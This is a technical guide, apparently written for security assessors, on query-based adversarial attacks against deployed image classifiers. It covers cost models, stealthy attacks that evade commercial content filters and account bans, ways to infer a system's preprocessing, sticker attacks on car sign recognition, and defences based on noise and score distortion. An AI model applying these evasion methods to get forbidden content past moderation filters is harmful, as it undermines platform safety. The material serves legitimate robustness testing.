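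$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Q_total is the number of all queries, c₀ is the base cost of each, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra penalty for each flag.

They then counted how many queries from existing attacks were flagged. ResNet-50 is not a content filter, so they treated the picture's original class as forbidden and counted every query that got this label as flagged. The table gives medians.

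| Attack | Perturbation size | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

OPT and its successor Sign-OPT search for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. Every attack in the table had at least half of its queries flagged. An attacker who loses an account after a few flags would need a very large number of accounts to carry out any of these attacks.

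A binary search for the boundary lands on the flagged side about half the time. Debenedetti and colleagues compared the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, the safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. The attacker can likewise start at an image the filter accepts and move towards the forbidden one in small steps, stopping at the first flag.

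Suppose the attacker divides the line between the two images into 1,000 steps. A binary search takes about 10 queries and draws about 5 flags. A step-by-step search takes up to 1,000 queries and draws one flag. The attacker can also take large steps until the first flag, then go back one large step and continue in small steps until the second. This takes up to about 63 queries. An attacker will accept the extra queries if a flag costs sufficiently more than an ordinary upload.

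This helps only when the attack is measuring a distance. When the attack tests a random pattern next to the boundary, the attacker can't know beforehand which side it will land on. The Boundary Attack makes only tests of this second kind, so it was hard to make stealthier. HopSkipJump uses 93% of its queries on such tests.

RayS uses most of its queries to measure distances. Across three classifiers, its stealthy version drew 2.1 to 2.4 times fewer flags than the original and needed only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries. On ImageNet, a variant that searched in two stages and stopped early drew 1.77 times fewer flags and also made 8% fewer unflagged queries.

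The L2 attacks needed a far larger increase in queries to become stealthy. A stealthy HopSkipJump drew about 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flags, but the stealthy L2 attacks made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries as the originals. The team concluded that such attacks may not be worthwhile against a real system.

### The test on a commercial filter

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS and its stealthy version on a commercial detector of nudity and adult content. They used 200 ImageNet pictures that another such detector had confidently marked as unsafe. The commercial detector returned a score from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag.

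This filter was harder to fool than the laboratory models. The team compared the two attacks at a change of 32/255 per pixel value, four times the limit in the table above. The changes were noticeable but did not alter what the pictures showed. RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, 79 of which were flagged.

The stealthy attack is cheaper when

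$$311c_0 + 79c_{\text{flagged}} < 225c_0 + 172c_{\text{flagged}}$$

It makes 86 more queries but triggers 93 fewer flags, so it costs less overall once the penalty per flag exceeds 86/93, or about 0.92, of the base cost of a query. Any real enforcement should easily exceed that threshold. By the same calculation, the stealthiest version of HopSkipJump breaks even on ImageNet only when a flag costs roughly 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query.

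To express the penalty in accounts, the team assumed that an attacker can use an account for seven violations. They took this number from Meta's published policy, which barred an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. On this assumption, RayS would use up 25 accounts for one picture, and the stealthy version would use up 12. The commercial service did not penalise flags, so the team lost no accounts in the test.

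An attacker might wait a day instead of opening a new account, or keep each account until the tenth violation, which would reduce the number of accounts needed for the two attacks to 18 and 8. Meta could also act sooner than its policy suggests. The ratio between the two account counts is more reliable than either count.

Debenedetti and colleagues guessed from Meta's and Twitter's limits that a flagged upload costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Even at that ratio, the unflagged uploads can cost more in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) considers a stealthy HopSkipJump attack that makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. It assumes that X, formerly Twitter, suspends an account after ten violations, so 100 flags would use up 10 accounts. But X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, and an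 attacker who opened a new account each time they reached that limit would need about 400 accounts for the million unflagged posts. The attacker could instead spread the posts over ten accounts, but that would take about six weeks.

Salmani and colleagues adapt the search to the ratio between the two costs. If a flag costs c times as much as an ordinary query, they divide the remaining line in the proportion 1 to c instead of in half, with the short part on the safe side. At a ratio of 1, this is a binary search, and as the ratio grows it approaches the step-by-step search. They also center HopSkipJump's random patterns on a point slightly inside the safe region, so fewer of them trigger flags. In some settings their attacks cost up to 40% less than earlier ones.

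### Money, time and accounts

This worked estimate uses the query counts from the commercial filter. The assumed prices, chosen for illustration, are $2.40 per 1,000 queries, which Clarifai charged in the 2018 example, and $5 for an account. The assumed response times are one second for an API, one minute for an upload site to show or remove a picture, and a tenth of a second for a device. An assessor should replace these values with the provider's current prices and measured times. Each cell gives the result for RayS first, then the result for the stealthy version.

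| | Paid API | Free upload site | Owned device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for queries | $0.54 / $0.75 | None | None |
| Lost accounts | None | 25 ($125) / 12 ($60) | None |
| Waiting time | 4 / 5 minutes | 3.8 / 5.2 hours | 23 / 31 seconds |
| Largest term | Charge for queries | Accounts | Time, once the attacker has the device |

On a paid API that doesn't penalise flagged queries, stealth only makes the attack more expensive. At these query counts, the charge is too small to deter anyone. It starts to matter when searches are very long, since 1.2 million queries would cost $2,880 and take two weeks.

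On the free site, nearly all the cost comes from accounts, and the total grows with the number of pictures. For 1,000 different pictures, RayS would use up about 24,600 accounts, worth $123,000, and the stealthy version about 11,300, worth $56,000. Running RayS on the same pictures through the paid API would cost $540. If anyone can buy access to the filter the site uses, an attacker could do the whole search through the API and upload only the finished pictures. The site's penalties would then add little to the cost, provided the site and the API process pictures the same way.

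When the attacker owns the device, only time limits the search. At a tenth of a second per answer, even 1.2 million queries would take about 33 hours. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked their own models with a single graphics card. Processing 500 pictures took between 12 hours and more than three days, or about 1.5 to 9 minutes per picture. The attacker pays for the device only once, so its cost per attack falls with reuse.

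All three columns should include labour, because someone has to adapt the attack to the system and, on the upload site, obtain the accounts. For a single picture on the paid API, an hour of a skilled person's time would cost far more than the queries.

### Errors that distort an estimate most

Assuming the wrong perturbation size can cause the largest error in a query estimate, since perturbation size accounts for most of the gap between 4,555 and 1.2 million queries. A spammer whose readers tolerate visible noise does not need the smallest possible change, and an estimate that assumes it would make the system look much safer than it is.

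Leaving out failed attempts makes an attack look too cheap. In Chen and Gu's test on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump had a lower median than RayS, 183 queries against 296, but only because the median covered the fifth of the images on which it succeeded. If the attacker gives up on an image after B queries and moves on to another, the expected number of queries per success is

$$\bar{q} + B\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

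where q̄ is the average for successful attempts and p is the success rate. With a budget of 10,000, this comes to about 41,000 queries for HopSkipJump and 594 for RayS.

The attacker's goal can change the number of queries needed by a factor of 20 or more. On ImageNet, the HopSkipJump attack came within a distance of 10 of the original image after 1,000 queries when any wrong label would do. When it had to produce one chosen label, it was still at 10.95 after 20,000 queries. Estimates for face login, where the attacker has to be recognized as a specific person, should therefore not use figures for arbitrary errors.

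Laboratory code often lets the attacker change pixels by less than an image file can record. RayS normally measures distances to within 0.001, but the smallest change an 8-bit file can record is 1/255, about 0.004. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is why the commercial filter was so much harder to fool. A query count measured without this limit will usually be too low, and resizing or compression can further increase the number of queries an attack needs.

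Published counts also apply only if the operator does nothing about long runs of similar queries. An operator who notices them may close an account before it receives any flags, so the attacker would need more accounts than the formula gives. But an estimate should include those extra accounts only if the operator has tested the monitoring against an attacker who tries to avoid it.

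## Testing the whole deployed system

A test of a deployed system should cover everything between the attacker and the final outcome. On a site where users upload pictures, this includes the program that decodes the file, the steps that resize or compress the picture, the model, the threshold that turns a score into a decision, and the rule that determines what happens to the post.

Testing the model alone can mislead, because the rest of the system may stop an attack that works on the bare model or add a weakness that the model doesn't have. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, mention an attack that exploits such an added weakness, in which the attacker builds a large picture that turns into a quite different one when the system shrinks it. The model labels the small picture correctly, but that label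 is wrong for the large picture that people see.

### The test procedure

1. Get written permission and fix the scope. If the product passes inputs to another company's service, that company has to agree too. The agreement should name the accounts, the highest rate of queries, and someone who can stop the test. Automated probing can breach a provider's terms of use. The team behind *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* accepted that risk when it tested four commercial services, but it used registered accounts, paid the fees, kept the request rate low and planned to notify the providers.
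2. Choose the inputs before the attack starts. They should be things the attacker would want to get through, such as forbidden pictures for a content filter. Drop any that the system already gets wrong, and report how many. The sample size limits what a failed attack can prove. If no attack succeeds on n inputs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 inputs.
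3. Write down what counts as success. This means the wrong outcome the attacker wants and the largest alteration the threat model allows. Some outputs need a threshold. For a model that outlines objects, the same team counted a success when the overlap between the predicted and true regions fell below half of their combined area. As a control, send each input again unaltered, and once more with random noise of the permitted size. If the noise alone changes the outcome, the attack deserves little credit.
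4. Set the query budgets. One should be the number of queries after which price or enforcement would stop the attacker. Another should be perhaps ten times larger, in case that estimate is wrong. Count flagged queries separately.
5. Run several strong attacks and tune each one. Include a query search, a transfer attack if the attacker could get a similar model, and the crops, blurs and overlays that real attackers use. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the right settings usually shortened the distance by a factor of about 1.5, and in one case by 15.
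6. Send every query through the real entry point, as an outsider would, in a valid file and from an ordinary account. Then send the successful files again later, from a different account, to check that they still work.
7. Report success at every number of queries instead of a single rate.

### Why one success rate is not enough

Suppose the attack on input i first succeeds after qᵢ queries, with qᵢ infinite if it never does. The success rate within a budget of q queries is then

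$$S(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[q_i \le q]$$

where N is the number of inputs and the bracket counts 1 if the attack succeeded in time and 0 otherwise. The next table gives points on this curve for four decision-only attacks on ResNet-50, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. DPAttack is the method that the study introduced. The team used 200 images and let no pixel value change by more than 0.05.

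| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the attacks look equally strong at 5,000 queries, but if the operator suspends accounts after 50, the result ranges from 16.5% to 55% depending on which of the three is used. With 200 images, the margin of error on the 55% is about plus or minus seven percentage points, so the gap is much too large to be chance.

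The HopSkipJump column shows the danger of relying on one attack. An assessor who ran only HopSkipJump would have reported that four pictures in five were safe and that extra queries hardly helped the attacker. The other attacks fooled the model on every picture. HopSkipJump does badly here partly because it estimates a gradient, which takes many queries when the test limits the largest change to any pixel value. By default, it also tests 100 random patterns at a time, so it can't succeed with a budget below 100 queries. The team had to reduce the number of patterns to get the 6.0% in the first row.

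An assessor can also count an input as broken if any of the four attacks broke it. This gives the most cautious success rate, but an attacker who tries all four uses queries on each one, so the query budget should be the sum across the attacks.

### Laboratory tests that overstate the danger

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, asked whether attacks that succeed more than 95% of the time within 1,000 queries in the laboratory would do as well against a cloud service. They found that the code for several widely used attacks gives the attacker help that no outsider would have:

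- It adds the perturbation after the picture has shrunk to the model's input size. The attacker therefore knows that size and has far fewer pixels to search.
- It feeds numbers straight into the network. A real client usually sends a JPEG file, and JPEG compression throws away some of the perturbation.
- In one attack, called Bandits, it lets pixel values fall below 0 or rise above 255, which no image file can store.

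They then ran three attacks with the perturbation added before encoding and resizing. They used 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, with at most 1,000 queries per image and a limit of 0.05 on the change to any pixel value. Square and Bandits succeeded much less often than on a local model. Square did worse because it had to search a larger image. Bandits did worse because it estimates gradients by varying pixels, and many of those pixels had no effect because resizing skipped them. The third attack, SimBA, succeeded about 5% of the time in both settings, a rate too low to fall much.

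All three attacks use the model's scores, so the experiment doesn't measure what a decision-only attacker could do. It also can't show how well any company's model resists attack, because Wu and colleagues tested their own service, DeepAPI, which runs three standard image networks. That was a sensible way to study encoding and resizing. They mention Google Cloud Vision and Imagga only as examples of services that accept JPEG files, and report no results for either.

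They also argued that slow replies limit the threat. A local model on a graphics card answers more than 100 queries per second, but a cloud service takes 0.5 to 2 seconds per query, so 1,000 queries take between 8 and 33 minutes. This would frustrate an attacker who needs one picture immediately, but Wu and colleagues also published a tool that attacks many pictures at once, which removes much of the delay for a large batch.

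The bigger problem is that none of the three attacks adjusted to the resizing, so the drop in success applies to an attacker who runs laboratory code unchanged.

### Weak attacks that understate the danger

Sitawarin and colleagues studied an attacker who does adjust. They first attacked ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and reached an average L2 distance of 3.7 from the original image. When they put a single preprocessing step in front of the network, the same kind of attack produced an average distance of 28.5. Neither longer runs nor extensive tuning closed the gap. An assessor who stopped there would conclude that the system was about seven times harder to fool than the model alone.

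Part of that increase arises because L2 distance adds up changes across every pixel value, and a photograph 1,024 pixels wide has about 21 times as many values as the 224-pixel version that the network receives. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest kind, which keeps one pixel from each block, the distance rose from 3.6 to 16.5. That is a factor of 4.6, almost exactly 1,024 divided by 224, so the typical change per pixel value had not grown. The attack was spreading noise of the same strength over a bigger picture, mostly on pixels that the resizing discarded. With bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels, the distance rose to 25.5 and the typical change per pixel value grew by about half. This is a real disadvantage for the attacker, but a person looking at the picture wouldn't see seven times as much noise.

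Preprocessing wastes an attacker's queries because it turns many different inputs into the same one. A decision-only attack learns about the decision boundary by sending slightly different pictures and comparing the answers. If two pictures become identical after resizing or rounding, the model must give both the same answer, so the attacker learns nothing from the second query. Random patterns also mostly change pixels that preprocessing discards, which makes the estimate of the right direction less accurate and leaves useless noise in the final picture.

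An attacker who knows the step can avoid this. For cropping and resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues shrank the picture first and ran an ordinary attack at the size the model uses. They then calculated the smallest change to the large picture that would produce the small one they had found:

$$x^{adv}_{o} = x_o + M^{+}\left(x^{adv}_{m} - x_m\right)$$

Here x_o is the original picture and x_m is its resized version. M is the matrix that performs the resizing, and M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which reverses the resizing with the least change. Rounding and JPEG compression can't be reversed this way. For those, the attacker applies the preprocessing to each random pattern before sending it, so that the queries differ only in ways that survive the preprocessing, and then converts the estimated direction back to one for the original picture.

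The table shows the average L2 distance that HopSkipJump reached when any wrong label would do. On the bare network it reached 3.6.

| Preprocessing step | Attack that ignores the step | Attack that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
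| Rounding to 4 bits per value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

For most of the ordinary steps, the attack regained its original strength or came close. JPEG compression even left the system easier to fool than the bare network. Compression by a neural network kept much more of its effect, and so did combinations of steps. When another attack, QEBA, had to produce one chosen label through resizing, cropping and JPEG compression in turn, knowledge of the steps cut the distance from 283 to 154, but QEBA needed only 19 on the bare network. (Some of that difference again comes from the larger picture.)

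Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that getting the preprocessing right matters more than choosing a stronger attack. Their figures support this for resizing, where the weakest attack that accounted for resizing beat the strongest one that ignored it, but not for cropping, where the choice of attack mattered more.

### How an attacker identifies the preprocessing

The attacker doesn't need inside information, because the system's labels reveal which steps it uses. The method works by guessing a step and checking the guess:

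1. Find two pictures with different labels, and bring them closer together by binary search until they differ in a single pixel by the smallest step an image file can record. This takes about 40 queries. The two pictures now lie just on either side of the decision boundary, so almost any further change in what the model sees will give them the same label.
2. Guess a preprocessing step, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels. Alter both pictures in a way that this step would erase completely.
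3. Send the altered pictures. If the guess is right, the model sees exactly what it saw before and the labels can't change. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change.
4. Repeat with new alterations until a wrong guess would have less than a 1% chance of surviving.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on models hosted by Hugging Face, a company with a large public collection of models, where they could check the answers. They picked ten models at random for each experiment. On average, it took 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 to identify a JPEG quality setting, and 49 to identify one of the common resizing settings. If the attacker had to consider every size from 200 to 800 pixels, the average for resizing rose to 632.

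Secret preprocessing therefore gives little lasting protection, because an attacker who identifies the step once can use the result for every later picture until the operator changes it. Many operators also use the same settings. ResNet classifiers, for instance, almost always shrink a picture to 256 pixels and then crop it to 224. The method depends on having the right step on the list of guesses, so an unusual step would take longer to find. Sitawarin and colleagues also measured the attack stage on networks they ran, so it is unclear how well the two stages would work together against a live service that penalises queries.

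The assessor should give the attack the correct preprocessing settings from the start, because the owner knows them and an attacker could learn them with a few hundred queries. The test should then add those queries to the attack's query count.

### Tests of commercial image services

The 2017 tests on Clarifai and a later one on a commercial nudity filter both found commercial models harder to fool than laboratory networks, but more recent results suggest the opposite. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested ADBA and its own DPAttack in 2026 on four image-labeling services: Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent and Baidu. It used pictures drawn at random from ImageNet. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the median number of queries for successful attacks.

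| Service | ADBA, limit 0.05 | DPAttack, limit 0.05 | ADBA, limit 0.1 | DPAttack, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (61) | 100% (23) | 99% (41) | 100% (16) |
| Google | 53% (26) | 100% (21) | 68% (24) | 100% (15) |
| Tencent | 33% (25) | 75% (23) | 56% (33) | 97% (17) |
| Baidu | 65% (25) | 90% (21) | 80% (24) | 99% (16) |

These are very low query counts. Wu and colleagues quote a price of around $1 per 1,000 requests for Google Cloud Vision, so 21 queries cost about two cents. The choice of attack also matters. An assessor who used only ADBA on Tencent's service with the tighter limit would have reported 33% instead of 75%.

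DPAttack probably does well through a real entry point because its starting pattern tends to use low frequencies. These produce coarse patches instead of fine grain, and coarse patches survive resizing and compression better.

The results need some caution, however, because the study gives no query cap or separate number of images for the commercial tests, though it generally uses 200 images per test. ADBA's successful attacks on Google took 28 queries on average, but nearly half of its attempts failed, which suggests that the team stopped each attempt early. If so, an attacker who allowed more queries would have succeeded more often.

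The bigger doubt is what counted as an error. Under the study's general definition, an attack succeeds as soon as the top label is no longer the correct one. A labelling service chooses among thousands of overlapping labels, so a small disturbance might replace "dog" with "snout" even though the service still recognises the dog. This could explain why DPAttack fooled Google's service every time, with a median of 21 queries, but fooled ResNet-50 on only 55% of pictures within 50 queries. The noise control in the third step of the procedure would help show whether it does. The study is strong evidence that a few dozen queries can change the top label on a commercial service, but weaker evidence that as many queries would get a forbidden picture past a filter.

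### Traffic signs and real cars

An attacker can hardly show a car thousands of altered signs, so researchers mostly use transfer attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried such attacks on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading US brands. They used three published methods and two public detectors to design stickers meant to hide a sign from the camera, and put them on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They then drove towards the signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of a parking structure.

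Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector. The team did three drives with each combination. All the cars displayed the clean signs on every run. With the stickers, the attack failed every time for 28 combinations and succeeded every time for two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the three methods had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car. One of them used a method that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, so a low laboratory figure did not mean this car was safe.

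Three runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate for any single combination. At 95% confidence, three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. The overall rate is more informative, though it covers only slow driving on sunny afternoons. Since these attackers made no queries, the study also doesn't show what an attacker who owned the same model of car could do by trying one sticker after another while watching the dashboard.

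Wang and colleagues also found out why a success rate per video frame can be misleading. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas a fake meant to make the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

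Suppose that the car gets m separate chances to recognise the sign, and that an attack works on each with probability x. Then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

If both attacks have a per-frame success rate x of 50% and get five chances, hiding the sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time. The team applied a more detailed version of this formula, which includes the car's speed and distance, to stickers designed with full access to the detector. The success rates of the three hiding methods fell from 57%, 87% and 48% per frame to 7%, 45% and 5% over the car's whole approach to the sign.

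The formula assumes the chances are independent, which is doubtful. A sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres probably has a better than average chance at 15 metres too, in which case the true rates for hiding would be higher. Memory also can't explain all the failures on the road, because no sticker fooled the one car without memory, and the car that two stickers fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones may explain the failures as much as memory does.

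### From a misread sign to an accident

In these tests, success meant that the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The team did not measure what the car or the driver did next. Several more things have to go wrong before anyone gets hurt:

- The error has to last long enough to change what the system reports.
- The car or the driver has to act on the report. In many cars, sign recognition only informs the driver, who can also see the sign.
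- Nothing else may correct the mistake, such as a map, another sensor or an automatic brake.
- Another car or a pedestrian has to be in the way.

A safety test should therefore measure the vehicle's behaviour. For a hidden stop sign, testers should measure whether the car stops before the line, how fast it is going if it doesn't, how close it comes to other road users, and how soon the driver steps in. For a fake sign, they should measure how hard the car brakes and whether the car behind has time to react. Testers should use a closed track, with dummies in place of people, at the speeds and in the lighting expected on the road.

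Each run also needs two comparisons, one with a clean sign and one with no sign. If the car does just as badly with no sign, the sticker adds little to the danger, because an attacker could knock the sign over instead. The owner should then work on how the car handles missing signs.

### Speech systems

In an early test of speech services, Zheng and colleagues attacked commercial systems using only the systems' final decisions (*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, 2021). In 2024, Fang and colleagues described an attack on speech recognition that sends the target no queries, so limiting queries would not stop it.

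The entry point matters as much for speech as for images. A transcription service receives the attacker's sound file directly, but sound reaches a voice assistant through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, which all change it. The assessor therefore has to play the recording aloud to find out whether the attack still works. The success criterion should also match the harm. A wrong word in a transcript may not matter, but a wrong command to a voice assistant can unlock a door or make a purchase, so the test should record whether the assistant carried out the command or asked for confirmation first.

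### When to test with full access

The success rate in a query test depends on both the system and how good the attack is. A better attack can raise the rate without any change to the system, as happened between ADBA and DPAttack. The owner can reduce this dependence on the attack by also testing with the weights, the gradients and the exact preprocessing settings. This is a harsher test than any outsider could run with queries alone, and it doesn't require the owner to guess how efficient query attacks will become.

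It is worth doing in four situations:

- Attackers could get the weights, for example from an app or a device they own.
- A successful attack could cause serious or irreversible harm.
- A close relative of the model is public, so that an attacker could prepare a transfer attack with full access to the relative.
- The query test went surprisingly well, especially after the owner added a defence.

A defence tested only against query attacks may do well just because it disrupts the current ones, and this is easy to overlook. Sitawarin and colleagues point to earlier work in which adding a little random noise to the inputs hindered all the decision-based attacks of the time, while preprocessing defences in general had mostly failed against attackers with full access.

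Masked gradients can make a full-access attack fail even when the model is vulnerable, so the attack needs repair if a decision-only attack does better. A full-access attack also has to target the whole system. Attackers with full access to the detector made the hiding stickers that dropped to 5% and 7%, but they had not planned for a car that remembers signs. A sticker built to work at every distance might do considerably better.

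The owner should report both the full-access result and the query curve. A remote service might fail on 90% of inputs when the attacker has full access, but on 5% within the number of queries an outsider can make. That service's security depends heavily on keeping its weights secret and its query limits working, so the owner has to decide whether to rely on those or make the model itself harder to fool.

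## Changing the model or its outputs

An owner who doesn't want to depend on secret weights and query limits can change the model or its outputs. Some changes move the decision boundary away from ordinary inputs, so fewer adversarial examples exist. Others leave the boundary where it is but make it harder to find, which helps only while the search takes more queries than the attacker can make.

### Hiding, rounding and distorting scores

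The simplest change is to return the top label without its score, which stops score-based attacks. Rounding the score also hinders them, but less. If a service rounds to whole percentages, the attacker can't see a score fall from 91.3% to 91.1% and has to make bigger changes to the input.

Neither change affects a decision-only attack, which would send the same queries and get the same labels. This is also true of any defence that alters the scores after the model has run but keeps the top label.

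Hiding scores still forces an attacker who was using them to switch methods, but the resulting increase in queries is now much smaller than the 54-fold increase of 2018. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that Square, a strong score-based attack, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 every time with an average of 74 queries. Under the same limit on pixel changes, the label-only DPAttack also needed fewer than 100 queries for most pictures.

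Some services have to return scores because their users rely on them, for example in medical decisions. Several defences therefore return distorted scores. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, distort the margin L, which is the gap between the top score and the runner-up. A score-based attack tries to shrink this gap to zero. Their defence divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and reports one of two values:

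$$L_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b), \qquad L_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h(L-b)$$

Here b is the lower end of the interval that contains L, and h is a constant between 0 and 1. As the true margin shrinks, the high value falls but the low value rises. Narrow stripes within each interval determine which value the service reports.

With their settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 8.0 appears as 9.2. If the attacker reduces it to 7.9, the service reports 7.23, which looks like a large improvement. A further reduction to 7.85 appears as 7.245, so the attacker rejects it. Every other reduction within the interval also looks worse, so the attack is stuck unless a single step takes the true margin below 6.

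Fu and colleagues tested this with the Square attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 2,500 queries each. They compared it with AAA-sine, an earlier defence that bends the reported margin into a wave. The table shows a WideResNet-50's accuracy under attack.

| Attacker's tactic | No defence | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept a smaller reported margin | 1.6% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
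| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accept a worse result | 58.1% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues treat 60.9% accuracy as the worst case for their defence. But the attack behind that figure is weak, since it left even the undefended model with 58.1%, and a better one might push the accuracy much lower. An attacker could also ignore the scores and use only the labels, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence "neither helps nor harms" against such attacks.

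Other recent defences of this type have the same limit. Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by a random number, which changes the scores but not their order, and Dashtbani and colleagues state that it does not work against decision-based attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that chooses scores to steer the attacker in the wrong direction. It cut the Square attack's success rate on an ImageNet model from 97.9% to 33.8% within 1,000 queries, again without changing the label.

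Users of these services keep the same labels but get less reliable scores. Random Logit Scaling raised the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 2.7% to 4.0% on CIFAR-10. Javeri and colleagues' method changed the scores for each picture by an average total of 0.58, out of a maximum of 2.

To test a defence of this type, the assessor should run both score-based attacks adapted to the defence and at least one strong label-only attack, and report whichever does better.

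### Random noise

An owner can also add fresh random noise to every input before the model sees it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that a small amount stopped most query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Noise can change the label, so it affects a decision-only attacker, whereas changing only the scores does not.

The noise almost never changes the answer far from the decision boundary, but it makes the answer nearly random close to the boundary, where decision-only attacks send many of their queries. Binary search is affected most, because one wrong answer can make it permanently discard the correct half of the line.

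The obvious remedy is to repeat each query and take a majority vote. Suppose that a reply is right with probability p. In n repeats the attacker expects pn right replies, with a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)). The majority is right 95% of the time when the expected lead over one half is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

If p is 55%, the attacker needs about 270 repeats for one reliable answer. At 60% it takes about 65, and at 75% fewer than ten. Noise therefore greatly increases the number of repeats needed, but only very close to the boundary. Where flagged queries are penalized, the attacker also incurs more penalties, because roughly half of the 270 replies would be flags.

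An attacker facing noisy answers can do better than repeat every query and take a majority vote. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts HopSkipJump to noise. It assumes that the chance of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. The attack estimates where the middle of the curve lies, how steep it is and how much noise remains far from the boundary. It chooses each query to give the most expected information about these three numbers, then calculates how many random patterns it needs to estimate the gradient as well as it could without noise.

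If noise flips each reply with probability ε, their formula multiplies the number of patterns by about 1/(1−2ε)². The attack then needs 1.2 times as many patterns when 5% of replies are wrong and 100 times as many when 45% are. The 100-fold increase is smaller than the 270 repeats needed for the majority vote, because the attack only needs the sum of many replies to be informative and can tolerate errors in single ones.

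They tested this on MNIST by randomly flipping a share of the model's answers. The table gives the median distance from the original image, scaled for image size.

| Answers flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump with three votes per query | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

One wrong answer in twenty was enough to make the ordinary attack fail, but the adapted attack still found adversarial examples as close to the original input as before. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same for several published defences that used random noise, cropping or resizing, and concluded that these offered almost no extra robustness. That conclusion is about how close the attack can get, and they note that it may need a million queries when the noise is strong. An operator who can stop attackers after a few thousand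 queries would therefore still get some benefit from these defences.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied how much noise an owner should add, mostly using score-based attacks. They found that the protection depends on the size of the owner's noise relative to the attacker's test changes. An attacker can respond by making larger test changes, though these make the search less accurate. If the owner then adds more noise, ordinary users get more wrong answers. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 73.0%. Fine-tuning the model on noisy pictures let them raise the noise to 0.05 with 71.15% accuracy.

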